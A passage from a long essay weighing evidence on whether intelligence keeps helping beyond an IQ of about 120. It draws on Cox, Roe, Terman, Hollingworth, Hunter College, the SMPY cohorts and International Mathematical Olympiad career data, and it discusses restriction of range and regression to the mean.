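Even if intelligence helps a great deal, we would expect a weak link in Cox's study, because everyone in it was eminent and this kind of selection shrinks correlations. The blogger Dienekes (2009), in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health*, quotes Simonton and Song's warning that it can reduce them to zero.

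In the straight-line model used earlier, where intelligence and achievement correlate at 0.5 and there is no ceiling, the effect reduces the correlation to about 0.12 among people more than 4 standard deviations above average in achievement. Their achievements vary much less than the whole population's, with a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 1, while their intelligence varies nearly as much, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

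If intelligence stopped helping at an IQ of 120, the correlation in the same group would be close to zero. In a sample of 301, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.06. So even with perfect IQ scores, Cox could barely have told whether such a threshold existed. She could not have done so with the scores she had, which were inferred from letters and anecdotes.

### Anne Roe's scientists

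An obvious improvement is to test eminent people while they are alive, as the clinical psychologist Anne Roe did in the late 1940s. Panels of experts in each field picked the leading American researchers, and she ended up with 64 (Roe, 1952). *A Study of Imagery in Research Scientists* (Roe, 1951) gives their ages as 31 to 60, with an average of 47.7, and most belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, the American Philosophical Society or both. They were physicists, physical chemists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists, and all were men. *Roe's scientists* (2013), a blog post based on her archive, lists Linus Pauling, B. F. Skinner and Julian Schwinger among them.

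Ordinary IQ tests would have been too easy for the eminent scientists Anne Roe studied, so she made three harder tests, as the physicist Stephen Hsu describes in *Annals of psychometry* (2008). She used difficult verbal, spatial and mathematical problems from the Educational Testing Service, which runs the SAT. Doctoral students at Columbia's Teachers College took both her tests and standard IQ tests, and she used their results to convert scores on her tests into IQs.

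| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical | 128 | 154 | 194 |

Not everybody took every test. Roe (1951) tabulates scores for 59 men on the verbal test, 57 on the spatial test and 39 on the mathematical test. Roe had tried the mathematical problems on a few physicists, who solved nearly all of them, so she gave that test only to the other groups. The verbal test was also too easy for some of the men, so their scores on it are minimums.

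Hsu thinks these results refute the threshold claim. He puts the average IQ of people with science doctorates at about 130. If intelligence above that level made no difference, the most eminent scientists would also average about 130, but Roe's medians are all higher.

The reasoning is good, but the numbers are unreliable. Two geneticists and a psychologist shared the top mathematical score, 27 out of 30, which converts to an IQ of 194. On the bell curve, about one person in five billion scores that high. The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950, and Roe had found three of them among 39 men, so the conversion must exaggerate at the top. This isn't surprising, since she had to extend it far beyond the scores of the students she based it on, and the standard tests those students took had ceilings of their own.

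Age also distorts the comparison. Men in their late forties who have spent decades reading and writing will know more words than graduate students, which would inflate their verbal scores. Spatial scores fell with age in Roe's group, so the men would probably have done better on that test when they were young. The students were also training in education. Roe would have had to test ordinary geneticists to learn whether eminent ones are more able.

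Raw scores avoid the problem of conversion, and they show large differences between fields. The median theoretical physicist scored 64.2 on the verbal test and the median experimental physicist 46.6. Anthropologists had a high verbal median, 61.1, but their mathematical median was 9.2, compared with 16.8 for biologists. Evidently someone could be a leading anthropologist without being very good at mathematics, or a leading experimental physicist with a verbal score well below the median for Roe's anthropologists.

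I would treat Roe's results as moderate evidence against a threshold as low as 120. The true scores could be much lower than those in the table and still be high for a group of scientists. The results don't help us decide whether 160 is better than 145, because nobody knows which of the men she studied got which scores.

### The school scores of Feynman and Watson

People who doubt that IQ matters much in science often cite two Nobel laureates, the physicist Richard Feynman and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Both supposedly had modest scores. Nautilus' extract says the scores were too low for Mensa, which takes the top 2 percent, but it gives no figures, test or source.

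Feynman's IQ is usually given as 123 to 125. His biographer James Gleick gave 125, his sister Joan remembered seeing 123 in the school's files, and Hsu uses 124. None of them names the test, which he took at school around 1930, when schools mostly used short group tests designed to sort ordinary pupils. Watson's figure, in the low 120s, seems to come from his own recollection of his schooldays. He was also one of the Quiz Kids and entered the University of Chicago at 15, so he must have stood out.

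A score of 124 would put Feynman in the top 5 or 6 percent. Hsu suggests that the test had a ceiling of about 135, and that Feynman got the maximum for mathematics and about 115 for the verbal part, which would average 125. This is conjecture, since no record of separate scores has turned up, but later examinations make it plausible. As a student at MIT, Feynman was among the winners of the Putnam, the national mathematics competition, and according to Hsu he had the top score. When he applied to Princeton for graduate study, his results in physics and mathematics were close to perfect, while those in history and literature were near the bottom. An average of such different abilities describes each of them poorly, and it hides the mathematical ability that matters most for a physicist.

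Hsu guesses that Feynman would have scored above 190 on Roe's mathematical test. Perhaps he would have, but her three winners show that a score of 190 on that test did not correspond to an actual IQ of 190.

Luis Alvarez is a better example because we know which test he took. At about ten he scored too low on Terman's test to join the study of gifted children. He later became one of Roe's 64 scientists and then won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Terman's test relied heavily on words, so it could easily miss a future experimental physicist.

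We also hear these stories selectively, because people rarely repeat a laureate's school score when it was as high as expected. Even if Feynman's score of 124 were accurate, so many people score around 124 that we should expect a few laureates among them.

### How many had been prodigies

No one seems to have a good count of how many eminent people were child prodigies. Cox's estimates don't provide one, because they describe general development rather than performance in one field. Her list includes some undoubted prodigies, such as Mozart and Pascal, and others, such as Faraday, who as far as anyone knows were not prodigies.

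Victor and Mildred Goertzel came closest to addressing the question in *Cradles of Eminence* (1962), a study of about 400 eminent people of the twentieth century, and in a sequel of 1978. They looked at their subjects' parents, schooling, illnesses and birth order. Simonton (1987) describes the work as more qualitative than quantitative, particularly in the first book. The Goertzels reported that three in five of the 400 had serious problems with school. This doesn't show that the eminent were slow children, as people sometimes assume, because a child can also hate school for being too easy.

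The psychologist John Hayes checked how long 76 famous composers had been in training when they wrote about 500 of their repeatedly recorded works. Only three of the works came from the first ten years of a composer's training. Mozart wrote a great deal before he was twelve, but orchestras play very little of it now. So even composers who were prodigies became eminent for work they wrote after long training.

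Even with a reliable count of how many eminent people had been prodigies, parents could not work out a prodigy's chances of becoming eminent, because nobody knows how common prodigies are. Suppose that one in ten eminent people had been prodigies and that, as Galton thought, one person in 4,000 becomes eminent. A quarter of prodigies would then become eminent if one child in 10,000 is a prodigy, but only one in 40 would if one child in 1,000 is.

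These studies can show that eminent scientists usually score high on difficult tests, which suggests that high ability is close to a requirement in their fields. But they all leave out equally able people who did not become eminent, so they can't show what becomes of people with high ability. Sidis, for example, could not have been one of Cox's 301 or Roe's 64, however intelligent he was, because he did not become eminent.

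Roe (1953) does describe a comparison group of less eminent scientists, who were university teachers in the same fields, but the test she reports giving them was the Rorschach, in which people say what they see in inkblots.

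## Children with very high IQs followed into adulthood

A study that selects able children and then traces all of them into adulthood includes those who stayed obscure as well as those who became famous. Lewis Terman began the first large study of this kind in California in 1921.

Terman once half believed that child prodigies burn out early. Terman and Oden (1947), in *The Gifted Child Grows Up*, recall that when he surveyed the literature on precocity in 1904, writers in four countries were so nearly unanimous against the child prodigy that he assumed they had good grounds. Testing bright children changed his mind, and he was hardly neutral by the time he started the study. According to Duggan and Friedman, in *Lifetime Biopsychosocial Trajectories of the Terman Gifted Children*, he already thought the popular picture of the gifted as abnormal and likely to burn out was mistaken and harmful.

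### How Terman chose the children

Terman couldn't afford to test every child in the state, so his team asked each teacher in grades three to eight to name the three brightest children in the class, the youngest, and the brightest from the year before. These children took a group test. Those who did well took a short form of the Stanford-Binet, Terman's own individual test, and the best of those took the full version. The cutoff was an IQ of 140, though Terman let in some children who scored between 135 and 139.

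The youngest children in the class qualified slightly more often than the ones their teachers named as brightest. Teachers judged pupils by how much they knew and forgot to allow for age, even when the form included instructions to do so.

The final group had 1,528 members, 857 boys and 671 girls. The 1,070 who qualified on the Stanford-Binet were about ten years old on average and had a mean IQ of 151. Most of the others were high school pupils who took a group test with a low ceiling.

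To check the method, the team tested every child in three schools and found that the teachers' nominations had identified about 90 percent of those who could have qualified. Terman and Oden admit that the missing tenth may have been quieter in class or worse at schoolwork. This matters because bored and silent children might also be the ones who do badly later. The team also left out schools that only Chinese and Japanese children attended.

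Studies like this usually go wrong by losing touch with people, since those who have done badly are less likely to answer letters. Terman's team did well at keeping in touch, and by late 1946 it had fresh information on 760 of the 822 men who were alive in 1940. About 200 members of the group were still filling in questionnaires 44 years after Terman's death, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman*.

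A harder problem is that Terman, according to Nature (2016), encouraged the children's careers as well as tracking them. The children also knew that a Stanford professor had picked them out. Both would make them more successful than a high IQ alone would have.

### The group at 35

By 1945 the group's members were about 35 on average. Terman and Oden compared them with the general population, but several of the population figures are their own rough estimates.

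| Outcome | Terman's group | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated from college | Nearly 70% | About 7% |
| Held a graduate degree | About 29% | 2 to 3% |
| Held a PhD or equivalent | About 5% | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Men earning $5,000 or more in 1944 | 45% | 7% |

They had also published about 90 books or monographs and about 1,500 articles, and held more than 100 patents. Two men held nearly half of the patents. As far as Terman and Oden knew, none of the inventions was of "epoch-making importance".

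Some of this success came from their families. About a third of the fathers had finished college, and the parents averaged four or five more years of schooling than other Americans of their generation. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin argued in the 1950s that children from similar homes would have done about as well whatever their IQs, but neither he nor Terman had a comparison group of such children to test this. The children in Terman's study graduated from college at about twice the rate of their fathers, and college was becoming more common anyway. The tenfold gap in graduation rates between them and the general population therefore overstates what IQ contributed.

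Terman and Oden also compared their group with Rhodes scholars, young graduates whom committees send to Oxford for their academic record and character. Of the American scholars appointed between 1927 and 1937, who were about the same age as Terman's men, 79 percent worked in the professions, compared with 48 percent of Terman's men. So selection by a committee at about 22 predicted careers better than a test taken at about ten. This is not surprising, since much of what shapes a person's career has already happened by 22.

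The results for women mostly reflect their generation. Fewer than half had full-time jobs in 1940, and Terman and Oden gave up on rating the women's success because there was no known way to identify the best housewives. The women who had scored 170 or more as girls included a talented sculptor and several writers, but no doctor, lawyer or college teacher.

### The most and the least successful men

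In 1940 Terman, Oden and a vocational counsellor went through the records of 730 men and picked the 150 most successful and the 150 least successful. Somebody like Sidis would have been in the bottom group. About six men in that group were more or less chronically unemployed, but 25 had professional or managerial jobs, and others were clerks, policemen and skilled workers. Some had deliberately chosen obscure civil service jobs that left them free after hours. A few of the men in humble jobs spent their free time writing or doing scientific work "of doubtful promise".

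After forty years of follow-up, Melita Oden repeated the comparison in *The Fulfillment of Promise* (1968). The 100 most successful men and the 100 least successful differed little in childhood IQ. This is probably the most quoted result of the whole study. In the Nautilus extract, Simonton concludes from the similar scores that intelligence did not determine which men succeeded.

These men had all been selected for high IQ, which shrinks the correlation between IQ and achievement, just as selecting people for eminence did in Cox's study. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2016) points out that the top 1 percent, from about 137 to over 200, covers more than a third of the whole range of IQs. But most people in the top 1 percent are close to the bottom of it.

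Suppose again that intelligence and achievement have a straight-line relationship, with a correlation of 0.5 and no ceiling. If Oden had picked the 100 most successful and 100 least successful from 750 ordinary men, the two groups' average IQs would have differed by about 24 points. If she had picked them from 750 men in the top 1 percent of IQ, the gap would have been only about 3 points on the modern scale, or about 6 on Terman's, which spreads out the highest scores more. Any instability in the scores between childhood and adulthood would shrink the gap further.

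So we should expect a small gap even if intelligence never stops helping. A threshold at IQ 120 would mean no gap at all, so it matters that "little difference" does not mean "none".

Terman and Oden's earlier figures provide a better test, though it gets much less attention. They looked separately at the men who had scored 170 or more as boys. If childhood IQ made no difference within the group, about a fifth of these men should have been among the 150 most successful and a fifth among the 150 least successful. Instead, 33 percent were in the top group and 13 percent in the bottom one. The percentages are consistent with 13 and 5 men out of 39, so the numbers are small, but they suggest that extra IQ still helps at a level where it is often said to make no difference.

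The judges' definition of success may have hidden part of the effect of IQ. They rated each man on how far he had made use of his superior ability, so a man with an IQ of 185 had to achieve more than a man with an IQ of 140 to earn the same rating.

Terman and Oden stressed other differences. The successful men scored far higher on perseverance, self-confidence and working towards definite goals, whether the men, their wives or their parents did the rating. The ratings were made in 1940, when most of the men had been working for years, so they have the same weakness as the ratings of Cox's geniuses. Success at work may also have raised the men's confidence.

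### Shockley and Alvarez

No member of Terman's group ever won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whom Terman tested and turned away did.

William Shockley grew up in Palo Alto, next to Stanford. Nature gives his score as 129, which was 11 points below the standard and 6 below the lowest score that Terman accepted in special cases. He studied at the California Institute of Technology, and shared the 1956 physics prize for the transistor. Luis Alvarez, a year younger, was born in San Francisco. He had a doctorate from the University of Chicago at 25 and won the 1968 physics prize, largely for his work with the hydrogen bubble chamber, a tank in which subatomic particles leave visible trails. (Nautilus follows the sentence about Terman's group and the prize with "Oops!")

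The usual conclusion is that Terman's IQ test failed at its purpose, which was to find geniuses. None of the more than a thousand children he selected became one, but two children he turned down because of their scores did. Some writers go further and say that IQ can't have much to do with great achievement.

Terman and Oden wrote that the choice of 140 did not rest on any assumption that children above it were potential geniuses. But Terman had labelled IQs above 140 as "near" genius or genius in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916), and he called the project "Genetic Studies of Genius", so the critics had some reason to judge him by that standard. The best reply to them, whatever Terman claimed, is that he was unlikely to select future Nobel laureates like the two boys. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying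 future Nobelists*, simulated his whole procedure on a population of 168,000 candidates, allowing for random error in the IQ scores and for the relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. They found that he was unlikely to select future laureates mainly because there are so few of them and because his minimum score was so high.

We can work out a simple version of this with the model used throughout, assuming no ceiling on the benefit of intelligence. As before, intelligence and achievement correlate at 0.5, and childhood IQ scores correlate at 0.8 with adult ability.

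1. The childhood score then correlates at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with adult achievement.
2. The two highest achievers among 168,000 people would be about 4.4 standard deviations above average in achievement.
3. Their expected childhood scores are 0.4 × 4.4 = 1.76 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 126.
4. Scores vary around that expectation, so each of the two has about a 27 percent chance of being in the top 1 percent. Since Terman's search found only nine in ten of those who qualified, the chance that he would select any one of them is about 24 percent.
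5. He would miss both about 57 percent of the time, and at least one about 94 percent of the time.

Shockley's 129 is thus almost exactly the score to expect from a future laureate in a world where intelligence matters a great deal and never stops mattering. It is also in about the top 3 percent of all children. If IQ had nothing to do with winning the prize, a laureate would have only a 3 percent chance of scoring that high. (This somewhat overstates the case, because we hear only about laureates whom somebody thought worth testing as boys. A laureate with a childhood IQ of 100 would never have come near Terman's office.)

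Terman could have included Shockley by lowering the IQ cutoff to 129, but he would have had to follow roughly 5,000 people instead of 1,500. Warne and colleagues judged that the changes needed to include one or both laureates were impractical.

But their simulation attributes low scores to chance. If Terman's test, with its emphasis on words, measured the wrong ability for physics, it would miss future physicists however carefully it was given. Warne and colleagues come close to this view when they say that predicting eminence requires measuring several abilities and other traits. The critics are also right that a school that admits only children with IQs of at least 140 will turn away some future laureates, probably more than it admits.

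### Ratio scores above 180

Sidis's admirers rated him far above anyone in Terman's group, so the closest comparison is with the group's highest scorers. Terman's table of Stanford-Binet results lists 26 children (18 boys and 8 girls) who scored 180 or more, including one girl who scored 200.

These are ratio IQs, and high ratio IQs are much more common than modern IQs of the same number. On the modern scale, about one child in 20 million has an IQ of 180. At the 1910 US birth rate, that is about one such child born every seven years. Terman found 26 children with ratio IQs that high in one state, in a school population of about a quarter of a million. That is about one in 10,000, the frequency of a modern IQ of about 156. Terman and Oden noticed this themselves, and thought that up to 3 children in 10,000 would score 170 or more, about 200 times as many as on the modern scale, where scores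 follow a bell curve.

The ratio especially favors young children. A five-year-old needs to be four years ahead to score 180, while a ten-year-old needs to be eight years ahead. Terman's highest scorers were two and a half to three years younger than the rest of the group. Some of them were probably no more able than older children who scored 150 because the test had no harder questions to give them.

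Even so, some of the children were remarkable. One seven-year-old, who received no newspaper attention, had a mental age of 13, which makes his ratio IQ about 186. His favourite reading was Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. He had "difficulties galore" with other children, but ten years later Terman and Oden thought he had got over them.

Terman and Oden compared everyone at 170 or above with the whole group:

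| | Men, 170 or above | All men | Women, 170 or above | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated from college | 85% | 70% | 63% | 66% |
| Average grade of A in college | 30% | 12% | 21% | 12% |
| Working in a profession, 1940 | 62% | 45% | Not given | Not given |
| "Satisfactory" mental adjustment, 1940 | 83% | 80% | 66% | 82% |

The high-scoring men clearly did better than the others, although the two groups had the same incomes. The high scorers were younger, and more of them were in careers that take a long time to pay. About a quarter of them had college records that Terman and Oden called only fair to poor. Among the women, high scorers had better grades but not better jobs. They also had worse mental adjustment, which could be a disadvantage of a very high IQ, but the figure comes from 11 women, and Terman and Oden warned against relying on it.

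David Henry Feldman, who later wrote about the six prodigies in *Nature's Gambit*, compared all 26 people in Terman's files who scored above 180 with 26 others chosen at random from the rest of the group. In his 1984 paper, he concluded that the extra IQ points had made little difference and that a score above 180 was not a sign of genius in the ordinary sense. The researchers had lost about a quarter of the participants by the last follow-up, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*.

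Feldman was right that scores of 180 don't pick out geniuses. It is much harder to tell from 52 people whether the extra points made little difference. On the modern scale, the two groups would average about 159 and 140. In the model with no ceiling, the higher group should be about half a standard deviation ahead in achievement. But only the men's careers are much of a guide to ability, and with 18 men in each group, chance would typically shift the gap by 0.3 standard deviations. A study of this size would miss a real advantage that large more often than not.

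Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, spent more than twenty years looking for children with IQs above 180 in and around New York, and found 12. Her husband Harry finished her book, *Children Above 180 IQ*, after she died in 1939, and it came out in 1942. She knew the children far better than Terman knew his, and wrote a detailed history of each one's family, health, schooling and friendships. The book is the source of her idea that the socially optimal IQ is well below 180.

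Leta Hollingworth's *Children Above 180 IQ* is much less useful on adult achievement. Several of the 12 children were still at school or college when she died, so she could not report on their adult lives. She had also found the children one by one, often because a teacher or parent already thought them unusual. The oldest had good academic records. "Child E", later identified as Edward Hardy, entered Columbia at 12, about a decade after Sidis went to Harvard. He had a distinguished career as a priest and professor of church history, though newspapers would hardly have predicted that career for the most brilliant boy in New York.

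### Hunter College Elementary School

Hunter College Elementary School, also in New York, admitted children like Hollingworth's at about age five, based on an IQ test, and gave them a rich and varied education. In 1988 Rena Subotnik and three colleagues surveyed people who had attended between 1948 and 1960, and published the results as *Genius Revisited* in 1993. The pupils' average IQ on entry had been 157.

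*Genius Revisited Revisited*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, reports that more than 80 percent of those who replied had at least a master's degree, and that 68 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. The median income was $75,000 for men and $40,000 for women, when the median American household income was about $27,000. Only two of the women called themselves primarily homemakers. Terman's women had similar childhood scores but were born about forty years earlier, and they did not have comparable careers, so the difference must be mostly due to opportunity.

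Subotnik and her colleagues were still disappointed. They found "no superstars" and wondered whether the school had made its pupils too contented. Malcolm Gladwell later cited the book as evidence that picking the cleverest children doesn't produce outstanding adults.

Gwern replies that this should surprise nobody. About one American in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science. Even if Hunter's pupils had been a thousand times as likely as other people to win one, the expected number of winners among all 600 would have been 0.6, and the chance of no winner would have been about 55 percent.

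Regression to the mean makes the disappointment even less surprising. IQ scores at age five have a correlation of only about 0.5 or 0.6 with adult IQ. At 0.5, children who average 157 at that age should average 100 + 0.5 × 57, or about 128, as adults. Gwern prefers 133, assuming the children came from a population that averages 110. Either way, most of the adults in the survey were very bright people of a fairly common kind, and Subotnik and her colleagues were wrong to keep treating them as a group with IQs near 160. Gwern estimates that about 32 of the 600 would still be above 157, but 20 to 25 is more likely, because adults whose childhood scores were similar vary less in IQ than the whole population does.

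Gwern also tries to confirm the explanation by counting alumni with Wikipedia entries. He finds 5 for the elementary school and 96 for Hunter's high school, which tests its applicants at about 11, when scores are more stable. This is weak evidence, since biographies usually mention a person's high school and often leave out the elementary school.

Only 210 of the 600 replied to the survey, which is a worse problem than the ones Gwern dwells on. A Nobel laureate among the other 390 would have been easy to find. But the researchers had only the parents' old addresses to start from, so someone like Sidis, who had quarrelled with his family and lived in rented rooms, would probably never have received the questionnaire.

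### Burnout and world-changing work

The evidence that burnout is uncommon among very bright children therefore has to come mostly from Terman, who kept track of nearly everyone in his group, and that evidence is strong. Nearly 70 percent of the group graduated from college, and almost half the men were in the professions. Those figures would be very unlikely if even a third of the children had collapsed or lost their ability on growing up. Of the 47 men who had scored 170 or more, all but one spent at least a year in college. Some people in the group failed, a few of them badly, but failures like Sidis's were rare.

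This refutes the Sidis fallacy for children with very high IQs, but not necessarily for prodigies. As children, most of Terman's subjects never performed at an adult level in anything, and hardly any were famous. A defender of the fallacy could still argue that performing in public at ten ruins people, but they would then be blaming publicity and upbringing rather than intelligence.

None of these groups was large enough to show whether world-changing achievement keeps rising with IQ. Suppose people with ratio IQs above 180 have a one in 1,000 chance of winning a Nobel Prize in science, a thousand times the chance of anyone else. Terman's 26 would then have produced 0.026 laureates on average. To expect three, he would have needed about 3,000 such children, and because only one child in 10,000 scores that high, he would have had to search a school population of 30 million.

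Nobel Prizes are so rare that a study of gifted children usually has to count more common achievements, such as doctorates or patents. It also needs a test hard enough to separate the children at the top. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) took this approach with adolescents who had reasoned exceptionally well in mathematics or language before age 13.

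## Differences within the top one percent

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the threshold claim famous in his bestseller *Outliers* (2008). He wrote that intelligence helps up to an IQ of about 120, and that further points bring no measurable advantage. He compared it to height in basketball, where a player has to be tall enough and after that other things matter more. As evidence, he listed the colleges that 25 recent American winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine had attended, which included Gettysburg and Holy Cross as well as Harvard and Yale. The list does not account for base rates, since less selective colleges have far more students in total.

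The idea predates the book and comes from research on creativity. In 1962 Jacob Getzels and Philip Jackson compared two groups of pupils at a private school in Chicago. One group had very high IQs. The other scored very well on tests of creativity and did just as well in school subjects, though its average IQ was 23 points lower. However, Getzels and Jackson left out pupils who scored high on both measures, and school tests do little to distinguish between pupils near the top of a class.

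In the same year, Donald MacKinnon reported almost no correlation between intelligence and creativity among leading architects. He had chosen them because experts thought them creative, so his result has the same restriction-of-range problem as Cox's. Lubinski and colleagues also name the influential psychologists Joseph Renzulli and Howard Gardner as supporters of a threshold.

Seventy-nine academics signed a 2005 letter to *Science* saying there was "little evidence" that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers.

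Everyone in the top 1 percent has an IQ of at least about 135. If the claim is right, people with higher scores within that group should not tend to achieve more.

### A university entrance test at age 12

Ordinary school tests have too low a ceiling to check this prediction. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, got round this by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, the university entrance test. He did so through the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which he founded in 1971 and where Montour later worked.

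Lubinski and Benbow (2006) describe the procedure in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*. Children who scored in the top 3 percent on a standard school test could take the SAT, which has a mathematical and a verbal part, each with a maximum score of 800. Their SAT scores varied as widely as those of ordinary high school students. Few of them had studied algebra formally, so they had to reason their way through problems that older students could solve with methods learned in class.

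David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who took over the study from Stanley, have followed three groups from these searches into adulthood.

| Group | Years identified | Minimum score, maths or verbal | Rarity for their age | Members | Doctorate by age 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972–1974 | 390 or 370 | 1 in 100 | 2,188 | About 25% |
| 2 | 1976–1979 | 500 or 430 | 1 in 200 | 778 | Over 30% |
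| 3 | 1980–1983 | 700 or 630 | 1 in 10,000 | 501 | Over 50% of those with 700 in maths |

("Doctorate" here includes degrees in law and medicine.)

The age at testing matters a great deal. By high school, both the stronger and the weaker members of the first two groups scored close to the maximum on the SAT. If researchers had first tested them at 17, the usual age, this ceiling could have looked like a threshold above which more ability makes no difference.

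The doctorate rates rise from group to group, as we would expect if extra ability still helps. But the third group was also about ten years younger than the first and came from all over the United States, while most of the first came from Maryland. Comparing people within the same group is therefore a fairer test.

### The top and bottom quarters

Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, made that comparison for 1,975 people from the first two groups. Within each group, they ranked boys and girls separately by their maths scores at about age 13, then compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter 20 years later. The maths scores had averaged 455 in the bottom quarter and 620 in the top quarter.

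Lubinski and Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters of the top one percent on doctorates, doctorates in science and technology, income, patents, and tenure (a permanent post) at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. The top quarter did better, and the researchers emphasize the difference in tenure. If higher intelligence made no difference above an IQ of 120, the two groups should have done about equally well.

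In a complete top 1 percent, the bottom quarter would have an average IQ of about 136 and the top quarter about 147. If childhood scores correlate at 0.4 with adult achievement, the straight-line model from earlier predicts that about 7 percent of the bottom quarter and 12 percent of the top quarter would reach a level that 1 percent of all people reach. If a higher IQ stopped helping above 120, the two rates would be almost equal. Wai and colleagues had nearly 500 people in each quarter, so chance would typically shift the gap by only about 2 percentage points.

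*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports a similar comparison of more than 2,300 people in the top 1 percent, this time by the sum of their maths and verbal scores. At least 25 years later, those in the top quarter were much more likely to have a doctorate, scientific or literary publications, a patent, or an income in the top 5 percent. Those in the bottom quarter had still done far better than the general population.

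### One in 10,000

Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed 320 members of the third group to about age 38. These participants had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, equivalent to a modern IQ of about 156. (The team usually says 160, apparently from a scale with a standard deviation of 16 instead of 15.) Participants had reported their degrees in a survey, and the researchers searched online for their jobs, patents and publications.

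By then, 44 percent had doctorates and 49 people held patents. Fourteen had founded companies, and one had advised the US president on national policy. The group also included a gunnery sergeant in the Marines and a regional director of a chauffeur service.

Output was very uneven, as Shockley found among scientists. One person accounted for 500 of the group's 872 musical productions. Seven people received nearly $20 million in research grants, more than three quarters of the group's total.

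Lubinski and Benbow list 501 members of the group, but the 320 are only those who had answered a survey in their early twenties. Those who didn't answer may have done worse.

A single group could have been lucky or unusual, so *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) traced a second group of 259 people. Duke University's Talent Identification Program had identified them with the same kind of test and the same standard. By age 40, their achievements were similar to the first group's. The second group included a holder of 43 patents, a lawyer who had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court, and a professional poker player.

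Both papers mostly compare these groups with the general population. Those comparisons show that the scores predict success, but they don't test the threshold claim. Under that claim, people at 156 could do much better than average but should do no better than people at 125 or 135. A comparison with the top 1 in 100 is therefore useful. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Gelman, 2015) quotes results for those people from a survey of about 1,650 members of the first two groups at around age 50. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, joined the study himself at 11.

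| Outcome | General population | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 10,000, SMPY | Top 1 in 10,000, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 2% | 23% | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research university | Not given | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one patent | 1% | Not given | 15% | 9% |

The doctorate row fits the straight-line model fairly well. The model predicts that the rate will roughly double between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 10,000, and the actual rate was 1.9 times as high in SMPY's group and 1.6 times as high in Duke's.

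The other outcomes are less clear. People in Duke's group held tenure at research universities at almost the same rate as people in the top 1 in 100. The two SMPY samples had nearly the same number of patents per person, about 0.4. Lubinski and Benbow write that the higher group is more accomplished, but these figures alone don't show it.

Age is probably part of the reason. The people in the top 1 in 100 were about 50, so they had ten more years to win tenure and file patents. The first two SMPY groups were also selected mainly for mathematics, while the others include people who qualified only on the verbal test and were less likely to become inventors. A proper test would compare all the groups at the same age. Until then, the comparison of quarters is stronger evidence against the threshold than the better-known results for the 1 in 10,000.

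### The Mathematical Olympiad

Lubinski and Benbow co-wrote nearly all of these papers, and they firmly oppose the threshold claim. Two economists, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, have tested a similar idea with quite different data.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils. Each country sends a small team, and the entrants try to solve six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. Almost all of them are already outstanding at mathematics. If extra mathematical ability stopped helping near the top 1 percent, their scores should predict very little about their later careers.

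*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point they scored was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.5 percent more citations, or about 29 percent and 55 percent more over ten points. According to *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the research, each point also raised the likelihood of earning a doctorate in mathematics and even of winning a Fields Medal.

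A Fields Medal is a much better sign of historic achievement than a patent. Agarwal and Gaule estimated that an Olympiad gold medallist was about fifty times as likely to win one as somebody with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. The exact ratio is uncertain because very few people win Fields Medals, but even a much smaller ratio would mean that Olympiad results help predict who reaches the top of the field.

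These scores measure skill at competition mathematics, not general intelligence, and that skill depends partly on training and enthusiasm. A teenager who loves mathematics will practise more, score higher and be more likely to become a mathematician. So the study is good evidence that differences in early mathematical skill matter far above the top 1 percent cutoff, but weaker evidence that differences in raw ability do.

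Agarwal and Gaule's second result bears on the surroundings claim. Among entrants with equal scores, those from low-income countries went on to produce 34 percent fewer publications and receive 56 percent fewer citations than those from rich countries. Each contest point is associated with 2.6 percent more publications, so the publication gap is equivalent to about 16 points. The citation gap is equivalent to about 19. In a typical year, that is roughly the difference between the lowest score for a gold medal and the lowest for a bronze.

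The true effect of surroundings may be even larger. If a girl from a poor country and a girl from a rich country both score 25, the first has probably had less coaching, so she may well be more able.

The researchers counted publications and citations, which don't show whether an entrant tried to do research but lacked support, or took a better-paid job in engineering. Either would usually result from her circumstances, but someone who became an excellent engineer has not wasted her talent.

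The Olympiad results therefore support only half of the claim about surroundings. People with the same score achieve very different amounts depending on where they live, but people with higher scores still tend to achieve more.

### Do the scores open the doors?

American universities use the SAT to choose their students. SAT scores could therefore predict later success simply because high scorers get into better universities, where they meet famous professors and earn an impressive degree.

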